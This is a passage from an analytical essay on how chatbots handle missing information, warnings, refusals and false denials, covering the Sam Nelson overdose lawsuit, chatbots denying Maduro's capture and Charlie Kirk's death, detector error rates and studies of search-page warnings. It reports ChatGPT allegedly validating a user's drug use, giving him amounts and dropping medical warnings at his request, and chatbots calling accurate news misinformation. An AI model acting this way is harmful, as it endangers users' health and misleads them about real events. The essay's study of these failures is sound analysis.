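The refusal didn't restore the warning, because ChatGPT's message was about the topic and Nelson could have received the same one about a thoroughly studied drug. It didn't mention whether anyone knew a safe amount, which was what he had asked. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes Drugbot, an alternative developed by the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy. It discusses drugs within narrow limits and directs people to human help when it detects signs of danger, such as overdose risk.

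Nelson kept using ChatGPT over the next 18 months. According to SFGATE, it began to give him specific amounts and to encourage his drug use. He died of an overdose in May 2025, aged 19. His parents sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports their allegations that ChatGPT became "a validator of harmful behaviors" and recommended the drugs that killed him without warning him of the risk. In SFGATE's slightly different account of the last conversation, ChatGPT warned Nelson of the danger but still gave him the advice, with a condition that he didn't meet.

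OpenAI responded that the exchanges took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to improve how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. In an earlier statement to SFGATE, the company called the death heartbreaking.

Scarcity explains only Nelson's first question, so the case can't show that a missing warning led to his death. A conversation two weeks before he died is more relevant to warnings. Nelson described a symptom and asked ChatGPT to leave out the medical dangers because he didn't want to worry. SFGATE reports that ChatGPT named a possible cause but told him the symptom was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he couldn't have answered that question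 without discussing the dangers. People using a search engine have no easy way to get the same sources with the warnings removed.

### Whether an answer keeps its sources' warnings

Guerra and colleagues looked at whether chatbots *add* a warning that a page lacks. When every reputable page already advises against a product, the chatbot only has to keep the warning, which should be easier. There is some reason for optimism, because Xie and colleagues found that models abstained on most unanswerable questions when every retrieved document gave a reason not to answer. But those documents mostly explained that a fact was unknown, and a model may treat advice against a product differently.

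A warning can disappear at two points. The search tool may not retrieve the passage that contains it, or the model may read the passage and leave the warning out. The chance that the reader sees it is

$$P(\text{shown}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the tool retrieves 70% of warnings and the model includes 80% of those in its answer, the reader sees 56% of the warnings. The wording of the question affects both rates. A search for "benefits of Ulvexa" ranks passages about benefits highest, and a regulator's notice may contain no such passage. Even if the model receives the notice, it may leave it out because the user didn't ask about risks. Memon and West's nicotine query produced this kind of answer, though one example can't show how common the problem is.

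A summary can also include every distinct warning without showing how widely the sources agree. Suppose eight of ten pages advise against Ulvexa for the same reason and the other two belong to sellers. A fluent answer might give one sentence to the benefits and one to the concerns. That would make the sources look evenly divided, when a list of search results would have shown eight against two.

A small experiment could measure these losses. Researchers would save ten pages about each of a few dozen products that every reputable source advises against, and two people would mark the most serious warning in each set. A model would then answer questions using only the saved pages, so that the search tool could not affect the results. Some questions would be about the product's safety, some about its benefits, and some about how to use it. The researchers would score whether each answer included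 the warning, whether the warning came before the benefits, and whether the answer conveyed how many sources agreed. If models included the warning for 80% of products when asked about safety and 50% when asked about benefits, about 40 products for each kind of question would be enough to detect the difference in most runs. Repeating the test with live search would show how many more warnings go missing when the model has to find the pages itself.

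The test would also need ordinary products with only minor warnings, since a model that called everything dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score. Services that only frauds offer would need a separate score, because a model could repeat every warning about individual lottery predictors and still recommend the one with the fewest complaints. An answer would pass only if it rejected the whole category and named no seller as a reasonable choice. For comparison, the researchers could ask about a similar but honest service that a model should be willing to recommend, such as an app that checks tickets against past draws.

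## The cost of wrong refusals, and whether people heed a message that nothing was found

Every way of restoring the warning will sometimes give it by mistake. When a parent asks about a real medicine, a chatbot might decline a question it could have answered (a false refusal) or say that the medicine doesn't exist (a false denial). After a false refusal, the parent knows they still need the information and can ask a pharmacist, but a parent who believes a false denial has little reason to keep looking.

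### Denials of real events

Some of the clearest false denials concern breaking news. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, and that sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google didn't make this mistake.

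Wired blamed each model's training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the ChatGPT version it used. But when researchers at the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. Its training is unlikely to have changed in two days, so the more likely cause is that it hadn't searched the first time. Searching takes time and money, and companies don't disclose how their chatbots decide when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computation to it. If that is right, a safeguard against hoaxes contributed to the false denial. True but astonishing news can look like a hoax, so such safeguards may fail most often on the biggest stories.

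CJR objects most to the suggestion that the user had been misled, because it could make people distrust accurate reporting they had already seen. In September 2025, the day after the activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in Utah, Perplexity's account on X had similarly told a user that a post contained misinformation because Kirk was "still alive", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, also lists denials of the shooting among chatbots' false statements.

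These cases show that false denials happen, but not how often. Full Fact published a list of 39 major errors from the first five months of its 2026 trial, and only four of them denied something real. For example, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A Gemini model said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, both before and after Full Fact published its check. But Full Fact mostly asked about false claims, which give a chatbot few chances to deny something true. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a channel for developers.

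### Rare subjects and languages with little web text

Someone who gets a false refusal about aspirin can find thousands of other pages, but someone with a rare disease or a question about a town of 500 people may have few alternatives. They are also probably more likely to be refused, because models tend to treat rare real terms like invented ones. Jung and Gonen also found that the three models best at abstaining on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, tended to abstain more on common things, meaning those with at least 500 mentions in the study's text collection. Some of the models' success therefore probably came from abstaining more often in general. A developer who chose a model by its score on invented names alone could end up with more false refusals.

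Even common subjects can have little coverage in some languages. Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues studied health searches in Amharic (about 57.5 million speakers) and Tigrinya (about 10 million) in *Into the Void* (2025). They wrote 465 queries about diseases and conditions common in Ethiopia and Eritrea, and collected the top ten YouTube results for each. They also collected 397 TikTok videos.

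When YouTube had nothing suitable, it tended to return something "close enough". The Amharic name for anemia literally means "blood decline", and searches for it brought up videos about blood pressure. Searches for HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, brought up videos about computer problems. A search for anxiety medication returned a 94-minute prayer video, and a search for a breast cancer cure returned a video about a fruit that supposedly kills cancer within minutes.

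Nigatu and colleagues don't report what share of the queries went wrong, so their study is better evidence of how searches fail than of how often they do. For the anemia search, a message that nothing was found would have been better than videos about another condition. But that message alone could leave the searcher without good information that exists in another language. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (2025) found that chatbots' health answers matched English Wikipedia even when the question was in another language. A chatbot may therefore be able to answer in Tigrinya when no Tigrinya page exists, although advice written for English-speaking countries may not suit the care available in Eritrea.

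A warning about unreliable sources can also be wrong more often for these searchers. When the study was written, YouTube's ordinary route for registering as a health source was open to providers in ten countries, not including Ethiopia or Eritrea. Nigatu and colleagues looked closely at 50 of the most-viewed videos and found no creator whom the platforms had verified, but confirmed from other sites that five of the creators were doctors. A chatbot that relied on official verification would have warned people about all five.

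### How many refusals would be right

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it reports a miss, if nearly every question has an answer. Chandradevan and colleagues set one of the relevance-scoring detectors they tested to refuse wrongly on at most 10% of answerable questions in a separate calibration set. It reported a miss on 46% of the Natural Questions items whose answers they had removed.

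Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, and 100 of them (1%) have no answer. The detector correctly refuses 46 of these and misses 54. If it also refuses 10% of the other 9,900, it makes 990 false refusals. Only 46 of its 1,036 refusals, or about 4%, are then correct.

If 20% of the questions have no answer, the same detector gives 920 right refusals and 800 wrong ones, so about 53% are right. In general,

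$$\text{share of refusals that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of questions with no answer, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of answerable questions that it wrongly refuses. With $r$ at 46% and $f$ at 10%, about 18% of questions must lack an answer before half of the refusals are right. If only 1% lack one, $f$ would have to fall below 0.5%.

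The 10% was a target, and the measured rate on Natural Questions was slightly better, at 8.2%. The table lists measured rates for Qwen3-8B, and the last two columns repeat the calculation using those rates.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions wrongly refused | Refusals that are right if 1% have no answer | If 20% have no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scoring, strict limit | 25.7% | 4.3% | 6% | 60% |
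| Relevance scoring, looser limit | 46.3% | 8.2% | 5% | 59% |
| Model as judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 2% | 35% |

None of these detectors would give trustworthy warnings if run on every question people ask a chatbot. They would be more useful on questions that often have no answer, such as those about unfamiliar product names. A developer could pick out such questions with the inverted-index check for unknown words and run the detector only on those. For health questions in Tigrinya, the share with no answer in the index may be well above 20%, which would make refusals more often right. But a detector calibrated on English might make more mistakes in Tigrinya.

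A mistaken report from the tool that nothing was found doesn't always prevent a correct answer. With the looser limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable Natural Questions items fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%, a difference of two questions out of 257. The detector probably fired mostly on searches that had gone badly, after which the model would have answered wrongly anyway. Using a model as judge reduced accuracy more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, the judge wrongly reported a miss at least once on 51.7% of answerable questions, and accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. Chandradevan and colleagues recommend calibrating the detector separately for each agent.

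### What people do with a warning

A correct warning protects only people who act on it. Robertson and colleagues cite two experiments in favor of warnings on search pages, but one of them provides little support.

*Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* (Ludolph, Allam and Schulz, 2016) describes that experiment, in which 279 people searched for information about vaccination for ten minutes. Half the results came from sites that opposed vaccination. Most participants also saw a box beside the results. It could contain an easy definition of vaccination, a difficult one or none, with or without a warning that the web contains false information on the subject.

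The warning had no significant effect on what people knew afterwards or on their attitudes. The definition mattered more. People who saw the easy version scored 1.18 points higher on nine true-or-false questions than those who saw the difficult one. The warning seemed to help people who had the easy definition and harm the others, but this pattern wasn't statistically significant. Ludolph and colleagues suggest that the warning failed because it didn't tell people how to recognize false information. The experiment was also small, with about 140 people on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

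The other experiment, by Epstein and colleagues in 2017, tested alerts that search results were biased. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports that these alerts reduced the influence of biased results on how much people trusted political candidates. This is better evidence that people heed warnings, but unlike a message that nothing was found, an alert about bias still leaves the searcher with results to read.

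Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran a larger test of two banners on 1,200 Americans in August 2022. Participants saw an imitation Google page about an unsettled Covid-19 question, such as whether wearing two masks helps. All the results came from unfamiliar sites, and on half of the pages one result contained a blatant falsehood. One group saw Google's banner, which said that results are changing quickly, another saw the researchers' own banner, which said that the sources' reputations were unknown, and a third saw no banner. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that one result came from a trustworthy source.

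Google's banner made no difference. The banner about unknown reputations lowered the average rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47, but which banner people saw explained only about 0.6% of the variation in ratings. The small print below the two banners was identical, so the headline must have caused the difference between them. This is some evidence that wording affects people.

The researchers call the lost trust a possible backfire but accept that it might be rational. Participants didn't know any of the sites, and the banner told them to be unsure of the sources, so a slightly lower rating seems reasonable. It matters more whether trust in the false results fell further, since a warning that lowers trust in everything equally doesn't help people tell true from false. There were too few ratings of false results to tell, and those ratings were already near the bottom of the scale,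 so they had little room to fall. Across the paper's three experiments, only 2.6% of the people shown a false result clicked on it. The participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than Americans in general, so people more inclined to believe the falsehoods might have reacted differently.

Both papers tested warnings that appeared alongside links. When a chatbot reports finding nothing, the user has no links to click instead, so the message may be harder to ignore. But it may also be easier to get around, because the user can reword the question until the chatbot gives an answer. The banner experiments don't show which happens more often.

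### Whether users want an answer every time

If Wei Xing is right in predicting that users prefer confident answers, companies have a reason to keep false refusals rare even when this means more hallucinations. Refusals fell between NewsGuard's 2024 and 2025 audits, which fits the prediction, but the chatbots had also gained web search, so the fall is only indirect evidence of what users want. Axios points out that both changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts, so users who welcomed them may have wanted better answers without wanting chatbots to answer everything.

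A refusal can fail to protect a user without driving them away. Sam Nelson kept using ChatGPT for 18 months after it refused his first question about kratom, though one case can't show what most people do.

Even if people valued honesty about gaps, companies might get misleading feedback on refusals. In the example where 1% of questions have no answer, up to 990 people get a false refusal, and many of them will find the answer elsewhere and conclude that the chatbot is poor. Most of the 46 people it protected from an invented answer will never find out. A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction ratings would therefore see most of the harm from refusing and little of the benefit. It could correct for this by counting the errors in random samples of both refusals and answers.

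False denials of major news are an exception, because journalists notice them quickly. CJR calls a failure to search for current events a product defect, since the companies advertise web search as the feature that keeps answers up to date. Such criticism gives companies more reason to fix a false denial about a president than one about a small firm's supplement, which only the firm and a few customers would notice.

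### What each wording claims

Developers can avoid many false denials by limiting the chatbot's statements to what its evidence supports. Four messages that a parent might take to mean the same thing have quite different meanings.

| Message | What it is about | Evidence it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know whether Ulvexa is safe." | The model's own knowledge | A good estimate of how likely the model is to be right | The model could have answered, or could have searched |
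| "I searched today and found nothing about Ulvexa." | One search of one collection | A search that ran and a tool that can report a miss | The name is misspelled, the product is new, or the pages are in another language |
| "No product called Ulvexa exists." | The world | A complete register, or a reliable source that exposes the invention | The product is newer or more obscure than the evidence covers |
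| "Every reputable source I found advises against Ulvexa." | What the sources recommend | Pages that the model has read and whose publishers it has checked | The search missed a favorable source, or the warnings concern a product with a similar name |

Before searching, ChatGPT had evidence only for the first kind of message about Maduro. It could accurately have answered that its information ended in September 2024 and that it needed to check the news. Perplexity did mention that its information dated from late 2025, but only inside a denial, where a reader could easily miss it.

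"I found nothing" is safer than a claim that the product doesn't exist, but a parent may still read it that way, so the message should include what the chatbot searched, when, and in which language. For an Amharic speaker asking about anemia, it could add that the disease is well known and that sources exist in English.

A chatbot can often narrow a denial until the evidence supports it. A national register of licensed medicines can show that Ulvexa isn't licensed in that country, even though it can't rule out that someone sells capsules under that name. Knowing that it isn't licensed may be all the parent needs. A chatbot doesn't need a register to deny that something impossible exists, such as a reliable lottery predictor.

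The message should also give the parent something to do, if Ludolph and colleagues are right about why their warning failed. After "I found nothing", the chatbot could suggest checking the spelling on the label, looking for the manufacturer's name and asking a pharmacist before giving the child a dose. After "every reputable source advises against it", telling the parent to keep searching could do harm, because many of the remaining pages may belong to sellers. The chatbot should instead give the reason for the warnings, link to the strongest one, and suggest what to do if the child has already taken the product.
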